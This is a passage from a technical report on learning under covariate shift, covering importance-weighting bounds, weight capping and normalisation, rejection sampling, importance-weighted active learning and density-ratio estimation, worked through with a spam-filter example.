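With W = 5, a second moment of 2.78, 1,000 classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, the sum of the two logarithms is 9.90. The two added terms are then about 33/m and $7.42/\sqrt{m}$, and their sum falls to 0.05 at about m = 23,300 examples. Without a shift, the same formula requires about 8,200 examples. The shift therefore multiplies the required number of examples by about 2.8, which is close to the second moment and far below W² = 25.

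The figure of 23,300 is not directly comparable with the 991 examples that were enough, with the same W, to train a classifier on the source and use it unchanged. The 991 examples are for the realizable case, which takes far fewer examples than the agnostic case even without a shift. The guarantees also differ. Target error is at most 5% in the realizable case, whereas in the agnostic case it is at most 5 percentage points above the weighted error, which may itself be large.

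The previous section's agnostic figures make a fairer comparison. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.05, the learner needs weighted errors that are accurate to within 0.025. By the Bernstein argument, this takes about 97,000 examples. An unweighted learner needed about 212,000, and its guarantee also required H to contain the Bayes classifier, an assumption that weighted training does not need.

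The bounds above allow for a classifier that is wrong everywhere. Good classifiers have less noisy weighted errors, and Cortes and colleagues give a family of bounds that reflect this by including the classifier's own target error. The simplest member of the family follows from

$$E_P\bigl[w^2\,\mathbf{1}_A\bigr] \le W \cdot E_P\bigl[w\,\mathbf{1}_A\bigr] = W \cdot \mathrm{err}_Q(h)$$

For a filter with 2% target error and W = 5, the right-hand side is 0.1. Replacing the second moment of 2.78 with 0.1 makes the square-root term about five times smaller. If the weighted error is zero, solving the resulting inequality gives a target error of at most about $3.2\,W\ln(1/\delta)/m$ for a single classifier, the same dependence on W/m as in the realizable case.

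### Why the second moment matters

A lower bound from Cortes and colleagues shows that the second moment is not just a by-product of the proof. Suppose that H contains a classifier that is wrong on every input, and that m is at least W² divided by the variance of w. Then, with at least some fixed positive probability, the weighted error of some classifier in H is off by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{E_P[w^2] - 1}{4m}}$$

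A classifier that is always wrong shows why the formula has this form. Its target error is 1, and its weighted error is the average of the sampled weights, which has variance $(E_P[w^2]-1)/m$. In the spam example, with $m = 23{,}300$, the lower bound on the gap is about 0.4 percentage points, while the upper bound is 5 points. The fixed probability in the lower bound is also very small.

A learner could estimate this particular error exactly by dividing by the average weight, so the lower bound leaves open whether some other estimator could avoid the dependence on the second moment. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, prove that none can in general. They study how to predict the results of one decision rule from data collected under another, which involves the same mathematics. For any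 estimator of the target average of a quantity between −1 and 1, some source and target make it err, with probability at least $\delta$, by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{E_P[w^2]\,\ln(1/\delta)}{6m}}$$

This result holds when the second moment is at least 3, $\delta$ is below 1/4, and $m$ is at least $\ln(1/\delta)$. The proof uses only two inputs, one of which is so rare in the source that the sample misses it with probability $2\delta$. Without that input in the sample, no estimator can determine whether the quantity is positive or negative there. The rare input is common enough in the target for this uncertainty to matter.

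### Unbounded weights

Bounds that contain W are useless when W is infinite. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, Shalizi (2012) calls the assumption of bounded weights "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". His example, like the one in the first section, is two normal distributions, one shifted slightly from the other.

A finite second moment is enough for a guarantee. Let p be the pseudo-dimension of the class of loss functions, which for classification errors is the VC dimension of H. If all weights are positive, Cortes and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every h in H satisfies

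$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_w(h) + 2^{5/4}\sqrt{E_P[w^2]}\,\left(\frac{p\ln(2em/p) + \ln(4/\delta)}{m}\right)^{3/8}$$

The gap shrinks roughly as $m^{-3/8}$, slower than the $m^{-1/2}$ of the bounded case. Halving the gap therefore takes more than six times as many examples, rather than four times as many.

Shalizi explains that the exponent 3/8 comes from a simplification. The underlying result bounds the deviation by $\epsilon\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\epsilon}$, where ε is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. Cortes and colleagues replace this expression with $\epsilon^{3/4}$, which is larger but easier to invert, and this gives a rate of $(1/\sqrt{m})^{3/4} = m^{-3/8}$. In *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013), Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri keep the logarithm and obtain a rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$ up to logarithmic factors. They also give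 full proofs of such bounds, because they judged the earlier published proofs incorrect or incomplete.

If a higher moment is also finite, another of their bounds removes the extra logarithm. For threshold classifiers and the two normal distributions from earlier in the report, which differ by a shift of 0.1, the formula with exponent 3/8 guarantees a gap of at most 21 percentage points with 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound that uses the fourth moment guarantees a gap of at most 9 percentage points.

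The tails of the two distributions determine whether the second moment of the weights is finite. For normal distributions, Cortes and colleagues show that it is finite exactly when the source's standard deviation is more than $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, times the target's. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by μ, the second moment is $e^{\mu^2}$, which is about 2.7 for μ = 1, 55 for μ = 2 and 8,100 for μ = 3.

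Small shifts in many features can also produce a large second moment, because second moments multiply when features are independent. A shift of 0.1 in each of 100 features gives a second moment of 2.7, but the same shift in each of 1,000 features gives about 22,000.

Cortes and colleagues also consider a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10, both centred at 0. The most extreme source examples have weights of order $m^{0.99}$, so a few examples dominate the weighted error. In a sample of 10,000, half of the weights are below about 0.13, while the largest is typically in the hundreds. About 69% of the target lies farther out than the most extreme source example.

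Their experiment used two-dimensional inputs. The source was an even mixture of two normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0), while the target's were centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). Inputs within distance 1 of the origin were positive, and the candidate classifiers were the lines that touch the unit circle. A vertical line separates the source's two centres and a horizontal line separates the target's, so the learner needs the weights to find the right direction.

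When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted training converged fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples and varied greatly over 40 runs. These results agree with the theory, since the second moment of the weights is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. But the two ratios are too far apart to show that learning starts to fail at 0.71, where the second moment becomes infinite.

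### Capping the weights

A common remedy for large weights is truncation, which replaces w(x) with the smaller of w(x) and a cap θ. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because mistakes on inputs with weights above θ no longer count in full. With a cap of 2 in the spam example, the variance that one source example contributes to filter A's estimate falls from 0.49 to about 0.08.

The bias may affect the choice of classifier. Suppose a third filter, C, mislabels 8% of the corporate mailbox, and all its mistakes are on work mail.

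| Filter | Source error | Target error | Average estimate with weights capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| B | 3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| C | 8% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Capped training still tends to pick the better filter between A and B. But it tends to pick A over C, even though A's target error is more than twice C's, and more data make this mistake more likely.

Raising the cap as the sample grows avoids the problem. Truncating a weight w at θ removes at most w²/(4θ), so the bias is at most $E_P[w^2]/(4\theta)$. If θ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, both the bias and the term of Bernstein's bound that depends on the largest weight shrink as $1/\sqrt{m}$. A finite second moment is then enough, even if the original weights are unbounded.

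In the experiment with a ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues found that capping the weights made no difference until they capped the largest 1%, which made performance worse. They used the true weights, and they expect capping to be more useful when large weights come from errors in estimating w. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* warns that an inaccurate estimate of w can increase variance and degrade performance.

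Cortes and colleagues got better results in the same experiment with another way to reduce variance. They sorted the weights into quantile groups and replaced each weight with its group's average. Using a single group is equivalent to ordinary training, and using one group per example is equivalent to full importance weighting. They chose the number of groups by tenfold cross-validation. The error fell faster with the averaged weights than with the exact ones. They describe these results, which come from a single artificial task, as preliminary.

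Metelli and colleagues shrink the weights smoothly instead. One version of their method replaces w with

$$\frac{w}{1-\lambda+\lambda w}$$

for some λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, λ = 1 makes them all equal to 1, and in between no weight exceeds 1/λ. If λ is chosen well, which requires knowing the second moment and fixing $\delta$ in advance, the error of the estimate is at most

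$$\frac{7}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\,E_P[w^2]\,\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

provided m is at least $2\ln(1/\delta)/E_P[w^2]$. Apart from the constant, this matches their lower bound for all estimators. They also describe a way to set λ from the data when a higher moment is finite.

Plain importance weighting has no such guarantee. For a fixed second moment, Metelli and colleagues construct sources and targets for which its error exceeds, with probability at least $\delta$,

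$$\sqrt{\frac{E_P[w^2] - 1}{e\,\delta\,m}}$$

The error of the plain estimate can grow with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, whereas the bound for the smoothed weights grows only with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. With a second moment of 2.78, a million examples and $\delta$ = 1 in 100,000, the plain estimate can be off by 26 percentage points, and the smoothed one by at most about 2. The construction that produces the 26-point error needs inputs with a weight of roughly 256,000, so that a single one in the sample moves the average by 0.26. If W is known to be small, Bernstein's bound rules this out. With the same second moment and sample size but $\delta = 0.05$, plain weighting does not have this disadvantage.

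### Normalised weights and effective sample size

Self-normalised importance weighting divides the weighted sum of mistakes by the sum of the weights instead of by m:

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The normalised weighted error lies between 0 and 1, while the unnormalised error can exceed 1. Normalising introduces bias because the denominator varies from sample to sample, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. Cortes and colleagues show that if the second moment of the weights is finite, the normalised and unnormalised weights are close with high probability.

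Normalising the weights does not change which classifier is chosen. The sum of the weights is the same for every classifier, so the one with the lowest weighted error also has the lowest normalised error. Normalisation affects only the estimate of how well the chosen classifier will do.

Normalisation does not remove the effect of rare, extreme weights either. Metelli and colleagues prove that, once m is at least $(E_P[w^2]-1)/\delta$, its error has a lower bound half as large as the one for plain weighting. In the case with a million examples, that bound is still 13 percentage points.

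Cortes and colleagues point out a more basic failure when the source and target are normal distributions with the same standard deviation but very different means. If the means are 6 standard deviations apart and there are 1,000 examples, the weights typically average about 0.005 instead of 1. The plain weighted error is then close to zero for every classifier, even one that is always wrong. Normalising makes the weights sum to 1, but the largest weight is often half the total, so the estimate depends mainly on whether the classifier is right about one example.

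The effective sample size summarises how unequal the weights are:

$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The effective sample size equals m when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In a large sample the weights average about 1, so it is about $m/E_P[w^2]$ if the second moment is finite. Metelli and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the plain estimate by $E_P[w^2]/m$ for quantities between −1 and 1, which supports treating the effective sample size as a number of target examples. In the spam example, 1,000 source examples have an effective sample size of 360. Rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with probability w(x)/W and uses the kept examples unweighted, would keep about 200.

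The effective sample size is the same for every classifier, but the accuracy of the weighted error varies. For filter A, whose mistakes all have weight 5, the 1,000 source examples estimate target error about as accurately as 184 labelled target examples would. For filter B, they estimate it about as accurately as 1,800 would, because work mail is more common in the source than in the target.

A high effective sample size can also be misleading, because it depends only on the weights that appear in the sample. A sample of 20 messages from the corporate mailbox has a 12% chance of containing no private mail. All 20 weights are then 5/9 and the effective sample size is 20, its highest possible value, even though private mail makes up half of the target. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 5/9 when it should be close to 1, but not after the weights are normalised, because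 normalising gives them the same average whatever the sample contains.

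## Rejection sampling and the cost of labels

A learner that knows w can use it to choose which source examples to train on, instead of how much to weight each one. Rejection sampling randomly discards source inputs so that the remaining ones follow Q. It discards most of them, but the learner needs labels only for the ones it keeps.

### The filter

John von Neumann described rejection sampling in 1951. Under covariate shift, a learner can use it as follows:

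1. Draw an input x from P.
2. Keep x with probability w(x)/W, and otherwise discard it.
3. If x survives, get its label and add the pair to the training set.
4. Repeat until the training set is large enough, then run any learning algorithm on it without weights.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning*, give the standard proof that this works. For any event A, the probability that a single draw lies in A and survives is

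$$E_P\left[\frac{w(x)}{W}\,\mathbf{1}_A\right] = \frac{Q(A)}{W}$$

The probability that a draw lies in A and is accepted equals 1/W when A is the set of all inputs, so the acceptance rate is 1/W. For any A, dividing that probability by the acceptance rate gives the probability that an accepted input lies in A, which is Q(A). The draws are independent, so the accepted inputs are independent draws from Q. Step 2 does not use the label, so under covariate shift each accepted input also has the same label probabilities as in the target.

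In the two-region example, w is 5/9 on work mail and 5 on private mail, so W = 5. The filter keeps work mail with probability 1/9 and always keeps private mail. Out of 1,000 corporate messages, it keeps about 100 of the 900 work messages and all 100 private ones. That is about one message in five, and about half of the kept messages are private, as in the target.

The filter also works with any M above W in place of W, but its acceptance rate falls to 1/M. Overestimating W therefore requires more draws but no more labels. With M = 20, the filter accepts only one message in twenty, but the accepted messages still follow Q. An M below W distorts the sample, because inputs with w(x) > M would need an acceptance probability above 1. With M = 2, private mail makes up only 29% of the accepted messages.

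### Any learner will do

The training set is now an ordinary sample from the target, so any learner whose guarantee covers Q works on it unmodified, even if it can't accept weights. If Q is uniform, the learner can be one that works only for uniformly distributed inputs, whatever the shape of P. Learners that tolerate label noise also work, since the filter doesn't change the noise rate at each input. In the agnostic case, the learner's guarantee is relative to the best classifier in H for the target, whether or not H contains the Bayes classifier. The accepted examples can also serve as a test set, with the usual confidence intervals.

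Pagnoni and colleagues use rejection sampling to turn any PAC learner into a learner for the target. They filter the source examples, using ratios estimated from samples, and run the original learner on the examples they keep. They allow for about W² draws per kept example because they bound the acceptance probability separately for each input. When w is known, the average acceptance rate is 1/W, so W draws per kept example are enough. Similar filters appear in boosting and in proofs about smoothed online learning, where the target changes over time.

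### Draws and labels

With 1,000 classifiers and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, a learner in the realizable case needs 199 examples from the target distribution. When rejection sampling keeps one source input in five, collecting them takes about 995 source inputs on average, and 1,100 are enough with 95% probability. If the learner filters the inputs before labelling them, it needs only 199 labels.

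Training on the source to error $\varepsilon/W$ takes 991 examples, almost the same number of draws as rejection sampling, but all of them need labels. Importance weighting needs just as many labeled examples, since positive weights make no difference in the realizable case. The table also gives the number of draws and labels needed in the agnostic case, for an excess error of 0.05.

| Method | Draws, realizable | Labels, realizable | Draws, agnostic | Labels, agnostic |
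|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training to $\varepsilon/W$ | 991 | 991 | 212,000 | 212,000 |
| Importance weighting | 991 | 991 | 97,000 | 97,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 995 | 199 | 42,400 | 8,500 |

The agnostic figure for unweighted training also assumes that H contains the Bayes classifier.

In the agnostic case, rejection sampling needs about 1.8 times as many draws as weighting and about a third as many labels when the same inequality is used for both. It appears to need fewer draws only because the two figures come from different bounds. The figure for weighting comes from the version of Bernstein's inequality in the previous section, which allows for more variance than a simple count of mistakes can have. Applied to the draws that rejection sampling keeps, that inequality gives a requirement of about 34,500 labels and 172,000 draws.

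In practice, rejection sampling saves labels only if the filtering happens before the labeling. An annotator with unlabeled messages can filter them first and then mark only the accepted ones as spam or not spam. If every source message already has a label, filtering only discards labels.

In that case weighting usually makes better use of the data. The earlier filter A makes mistakes only on private mail, and filter B makes them only on work mail. The table shows how many labelled target messages are needed to estimate each filter's error rate as accurately as with 1,000 source messages.

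| Classifier | Rejection sampling (about 200 labels) | Plain weights (1,000 labels) | Normalised weights (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 200 | 184 | 210 |
| Filter B | 200 | about 1,800 | about 1,700 |

In large samples, estimating the target error e with normalised weights is at least as accurate as using rejection sampling on the same draws. Each draw contributes a variance of $E_P[w^2(\mathbf{1}_A - e)^2]$ with normalised weights and $W \cdot E_P[w(\mathbf{1}_A - e)^2]$ with rejection sampling. The first cannot exceed the second, because w is at most W.

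The comparison per label is less one-sided. Compared with weighting, rejection sampling makes each label about five times as useful for filter A but a little over half as useful for filter B.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Weighting and rejection sampling are special cases of one scheme. Suppose that the learner requests the label of x with probability p(x) and gives each labelled example the weight w(x)/p(x). The weighted error remains an unbiased estimate of the target error, because p cancels when we take the average:

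$$E_P\left[p(x) \cdot \frac{w(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_A\right] = \mathrm{err}_Q(h)$$

Ordinary importance weighting has p = 1. Rejection sampling has p = w/W, which gives every labelled example the same weight, W.

The learner buys an average of $E_P[p]$ labels per draw, and the second moment of its estimate is at most $E_P[w^2/p]$ per draw. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two expectations is at least 1, with equality only when p is proportional to w. Rejection sampling chooses p this way, so by this measure it uses labels most efficiently when the learner doesn't know where the classifier makes mistakes. Ordinary weighting labels every draw, so its product is the second moment of w, which is 2.78 in the spam example.

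A learner with some information about where the mistakes lie can use fewer labels. If all the candidate filters agree on work mail, labels for work mail cannot help choose between them. Out of 1,000 messages, rejection sampling would still request labels for about 100 work messages. The learner could skip those and label only the 100 private messages.

Choosing which inputs to label can save many more labels than rejection sampling does. If the 1,000 classifiers are thresholds on a line and one of them is perfect, the learner can sort the 199 accepted inputs and find where the labels switch by binary search, which takes 8 labels. Without rejection sampling, binary search over 991 source inputs takes 10.

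### Importance-weighted active learning

In active learning, the learner decides which inputs to label as it goes. Many early methods label only inputs near the current decision boundary or inputs on which a few candidate classifiers disagree. The labeled data then no longer represent the distribution, so if no classifier in H is perfect, these methods may never find the best one, however many labels they use.

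Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct this bias with weights. In their setting source and target are the same, so w = 1 everywhere, and the only shift is the one that the learner creates by its choice of queries. Inputs arrive one at a time. At step t the learner sees $x_t$, computes a probability $p_t$ from $x_t$ and everything it has seen so far, and requests the label with that probability. A labelled example gets weight $1/p_t$. After T inputs, the estimated error of h is

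$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_t}{p_t}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_t) \neq y_t]$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the learner requested the label and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased for any rule that sets $p_t$ above zero. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out why the correction is exact: the learner set the selection probabilities itself, so it knows them and does not have to estimate a density ratio.

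A very small $p_t$ produces a very large weight, and the simplest remedy is a floor. If $p_t$ is never below $p_{\min}$, no weight exceeds $1/p_{\min}$, which plays the part of W. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated error of every classifier in H is then within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true error. The terms of the sum are not independent, because $p_t$ depends on earlier labels. But each term has the right average given the past, and that is enough for Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. Compared with ordinary supervised learning, the cost rises by a factor of at most $2/p_{\min}^2$, which is 200 for a floor of 0.1.

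A second rule for setting $p_t$ needs no floor. The learner keeps only surviving classifiers, whose weighted error is close to the lowest so far. It sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss on $x_t$ between any two survivors, over all possible labels. To compare two survivors, the learner needs only the difference between their losses, which on $x_t$ is at most $p_t$, so dividing this difference by $p_t$ never gives a number above 1, however small $p_t$ is.

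With a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, $p_t$ can take any value between 0 and 1. With classification error, $p_t$ is 1 if the surviving hypotheses disagree about $x_t$ and 0 if they agree, so the learner requests a label exactly when they disagree.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this rule never eliminates the best classifier, and the excess error of the classifier it returns shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are large: with 1,000 classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, reaching an excess error of 0.05 takes about 560,000 inputs, compared with 8,500 for ordinary agnostic learning. But the learner may request labels for only a small fraction of those inputs.

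How small depends on how quickly the disagreement between good classifiers dies out. The disagreement coefficient θ measures this. For classification error, it is the smallest number such that, for every r, the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs differ from it, between them, on at most a fraction θr. For thresholds under a uniform distribution, θ = 2. If the best classifier in H has error η, the expected number of labels among the first T inputs is at most

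$$4\theta\left(\eta T + O\left(\sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)}\right)\right)$$

When η = 0, the number of labels grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$. When η = 0.05 and θ = 2, the first term alone allows the learner to label 40% of the stream.

Some growth in proportion to ηT is unavoidable. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, for any class of VC dimension d > 1, there is a distribution on which every active learner needs at least about $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach error $\eta + \varepsilon$. In their construction, one very common input has an obvious label, and d − 1 rare inputs have nearly random labels. An active learner can skip the common input but must still query the rare ones many times. A learner that labels everything needs about $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$ labels on the same construction, so when the best error η is 10%, active learning can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor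 of about ten.

The measured reduction in labels is smaller than the theory allows in the best cases. The first experiment used 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s from the MNIST dataset and linear classifiers with logistic loss. The active learner requested fewer than a third of the labels and performed about as well as one trained on all of them.

A simpler version trains ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and raises the query probability, from a floor of 0.1, where the trees disagree. On the same images it matched ordinary training with 65.6% of the labels. In the full version of their paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues also report results on five benchmark datasets:

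| Dataset | Share of labels requested | Error, active | Error, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| letter | 75.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

They say the savings come with no sacrifice in performance, which fits four of the five datasets better than "letter". The large improvement on "pima" was measured on only 230 test examples, so a single error rate has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

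The decision-tree learner in these experiments took unweighted examples, so Beygelzimer and colleagues removed the weights by rejection sampling, which keeps each labelled example with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights are divided by their largest possible value, this probability is $p_{\min}/p_t$. Every input then has the same probability of being labelled and kept, $p_t \times p_{\min}/p_t = p_{\min}$, so a single pass would have undone the active selection and been equivalent to labelling a random tenth of the data. They used costing, which repeats the pass with fresh random choices and combines the resulting classifiers, so that more of the labels contribute.

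*Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) criticises the method for having to accept or decline inputs as they arrive, and for relying on a finite class of classifiers. It proposes sampling from a pool of unlabelled inputs available from the start, so the learner can compare them before choosing.

### Sampling when W is infinite

If W is infinite, the probability w(x)/W is zero and the filter keeps nothing. Block and Polyanskiy accept a small error instead. They discard every input whose ratio exceeds a cut-off M and apply the usual filter to the rest.

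Let $\tau = Q(w > M)$ be the target probability that the density ratio $w$ exceeds the cut-off $M$. Rejection sampling accepts a fraction $(1-\tau)/M$ of the examples, and the accepted examples follow Q restricted to inputs with $w \le M$. The total variation distance between this restricted target and Q is exactly $\tau$, so a classifier with error $\varepsilon$ on the restricted target has error at most $\varepsilon + \tau$ on Q. Only a higher cut-off can reduce $\tau$.

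For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, a cut-off that discards 1% of the target gives the following costs.

| Distance between the means | Second moment of w | Cut-off M | Draws per kept input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 55 | 775 | 783 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 97,000 | 98,000 |

For the smallest shift, giving up 1% of the target reduces the cost from infinity to 1.3 draws.

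In the earlier example, 1% of the target comes from a set with source probability one in a million, so exact rejection sampling takes 10,000 draws per kept input. Discarding inputs whose density ratio exceeds a cut-off of 1 reduces this to about one draw, but the training set then contains no inputs from the rare set, and the classifier may be wrong on all of them. A learner can instead keep every input above the cut-off, which brings the sample at least as close to Q and leaves a few of the rare inputs in it.

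The cut-off that a given τ requires depends on the tail of w. The average of w under Q equals its second moment under P, so Markov's inequality gives

$$Q(w > M) \le \frac{E_P[w^2]}{M}$$

A cut-off of $E_P[w^2]/\varepsilon$ therefore discards at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the target. Block and Polyanskiy prove bounds of this kind for f-divergences, including the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which is the second moment minus 1, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln w under Q. The next table gives, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of source draws that are enough to select one input whose distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of Q.

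| What is finite | Draws that suffice |
|---|---|
| Ratio bound W | W |
| Fourth moment of w | grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ |
| KL divergence | exponential in $\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon$ |
| Total variation distance only | no number suffices in general |

### Why no sampler can do much better

Block and Polyanskiy also prove that no other way of selecting an input from the same draws can greatly improve on these numbers. Suppose a rule picks one of n draws from P, by any method. The pick can lie in a set A only if at least one of the draws does, which has probability at most n · P(A). The distribution of the pick therefore has a density ratio of at most n relative to P.

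Consequently, no rule can select an exact draw from Q out of fewer than W source draws. For samplers that can keep drawing for as long as they need, *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation* (2025) reports a result of Goc and Flamich that any exact scheme deciding on each draw before seeing later ones needs at least order W draws in expectation.

For approximate sampling, the hard cases involve a single rare set A with

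$$P(A) = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad Q(A) = 2\varepsilon$$

The selected input lies in A with probability at most $\varepsilon$, but an input from Q lies in A with probability $2\varepsilon$, so the total variation distance between their distributions is at least $\varepsilon$. The density ratio on A is 2n. The only remaining question is whether a bound on a given divergence rules out such a pair of distributions.

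The set A adds about $4\varepsilon n$ to the chi-squared divergence, so a limit on chi-squared excludes the pair only once n is of order $\chi^2/\varepsilon$. A adds about $2\varepsilon\ln(2n)$ to the KL divergence, so a limit on KL excludes the pair only once n is exponential in $\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon$. A limit on total variation cannot exclude the pair for any n. If P(A) = 0 and Q(A) is small, the total variation distance is small too, but source draws will never produce an input from A.

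These lower bounds have the same form as the upper bounds, but the constants leave a wide gap. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the lower bound is 3 draws and the upper bound is about 320. For a KL divergence of 1, the lower bound is 11,000 and the upper bound is about $10^{35}$, because the constants are inside an exponential. The lower-bound construction uses a different pair of distributions for each n. Block and Polyanskiy also obtain a single pair that is hard for every large n, but with a slightly weaker bound.

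*Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) improves an existing sampler, but it also strengthens an earlier result that approximate sampling is impractical for general distributions.

A target distribution that is hard to sample from can still be easy to learn. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example with two spheres, filtering source samples can never produce a target input, but transferring the classifier does not increase its error.

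Weighting also works better than rejection sampling when the density ratio is unbounded. Suppose the ratio has a finite second moment and the learner wants to estimate the error of every classifier in H to within $\varepsilon$. Rejection sampling then needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ accepted examples. Each takes about $1/\varepsilon$ draws, because the cut-off on the ratio has to rise as $\varepsilon$ falls, so the total is of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ draws.

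Block and Polyanskiy obtain the same rate for importance weighting over a broad family of classes, though they think their analysis of weighting may be loose and their analysis of rejection sampling is essentially tight. For classes of finite pseudo-dimension, they cite the $m^{-3/8}$ bound from the previous section, which corresponds to $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ draws. The later $1/\sqrt{m}$ bound lowers this to $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Weighting then needs fewer draws than rejection sampling by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$, but the same order of labels, because rejection sampling labels only the $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws it accepts.

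### Ratios known up to a constant

Sometimes the learner knows the density ratio w only up to a constant factor. In the spam example, it might know only that w is nine times as large on private mail as on work mail. It can then use an unnormalised ratio λ that is 1 on work mail and 9 on private mail. Here λ = Z · w with Z = 1.8, but the learner does not know the value of Z.

Rejection sampling does not need Z, because dividing λ by its largest value gives the same survival probabilities as before, 1/9 and 1. Weighted training does not need Z either, but the learner needs Z or normalised weights to estimate the error of the chosen classifier.

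A cut-off on the density ratio is harder to set when the ratio is known only up to a constant factor. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, show that about as many draws are enough as when the constant is known. Their algorithm, a version of A* sampling, compares the draws with one another instead of accepting or rejecting each one, so the unknown constant does not affect its choice. If the ratio exceeds M on at most about $\varepsilon$ of the target's probability mass, then about $M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws suffice to select an input whose distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of Q.

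Estimating Z takes more draws than selecting an input that follows Q. In the spam example, estimating Z with a standard error of 5% by averaging λ over source messages takes about 700 draws, whereas selecting a message that follows Q takes five on average. Block and Shetty prove that, whenever W is finite, the number of draws needed to select one input grows only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the number needed to estimate Z to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

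## Estimating the ratio from samples

Weighting and filtering both need the density ratio w(x), which the learner usually has to estimate. The ratio depends only on how often inputs occur under P and Q, so unlabelled samples from both are enough. If there are only a few possible inputs, a few hundred samples from each distribution will do. If there are very many, estimating w can take more data than anyone could collect, unless the learner assumes that w or the labels vary in some regular way.

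### Three kinds of estimator

If the set of inputs is finite, the learner can estimate the ratio by counting. The estimate $\hat w(x)$ is the share of x in the target sample divided by its share in the source sample. Suppose the user of the spam filter has 1,000 corporate messages, including 100 private ones, and 200 messages from the personal computer, including 100 private ones. The estimate for private mail is 0.5/0.1 = 5, with a standard error of about 0.6.

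Counting is useless when nearly every input is unique, as the full text of an email is. The learner can instead train a second classifier to tell the two samples apart. In a mixture of $n_P$ source inputs and $n_Q$ target inputs, the probability that an input x came from the target is

$$g(x) = \frac{n_Q\,Q(x)}{n_Q\,Q(x) + n_P\,P(x)}$$

Dividing g by 1 − g gives odds of $(n_Q/n_P)\,w(x)$, so

$$w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

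Any classifier that outputs probabilities gives an estimate of g. In the spam example, the mixture contains 100 private messages from each sample, so the odds for private mail are 1. Multiplying these odds by 1,000/200 gives a ratio of 5 again.

Large ratios are hard to estimate this way. With equal sample sizes, g = 0.99 means w = 99 and g = 0.999 means w = 999, so an error of less than one percentage point in g can change a weight tenfold. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* points out that the theory of these methods typically assumes that w has a known parametric form, such as an exponential. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ satisfy that assumption, because the ratio of the second density to the first is $e^{\mu x - \mu^2/2}$.

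Direct matching methods fit the weights without a second classifier. Kernel mean matching weights the source inputs so that the weighted averages of many features over the source sample are close to their unweighted averages over the target sample. If the only feature is whether a message is private, the weights must raise the private share from 10% in the source to 50% in the target, so they average 5 on private mail and 5/9 on work mail.

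Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared error of $\hat w$ under P. This seems to require knowing w, but expanding the square gives

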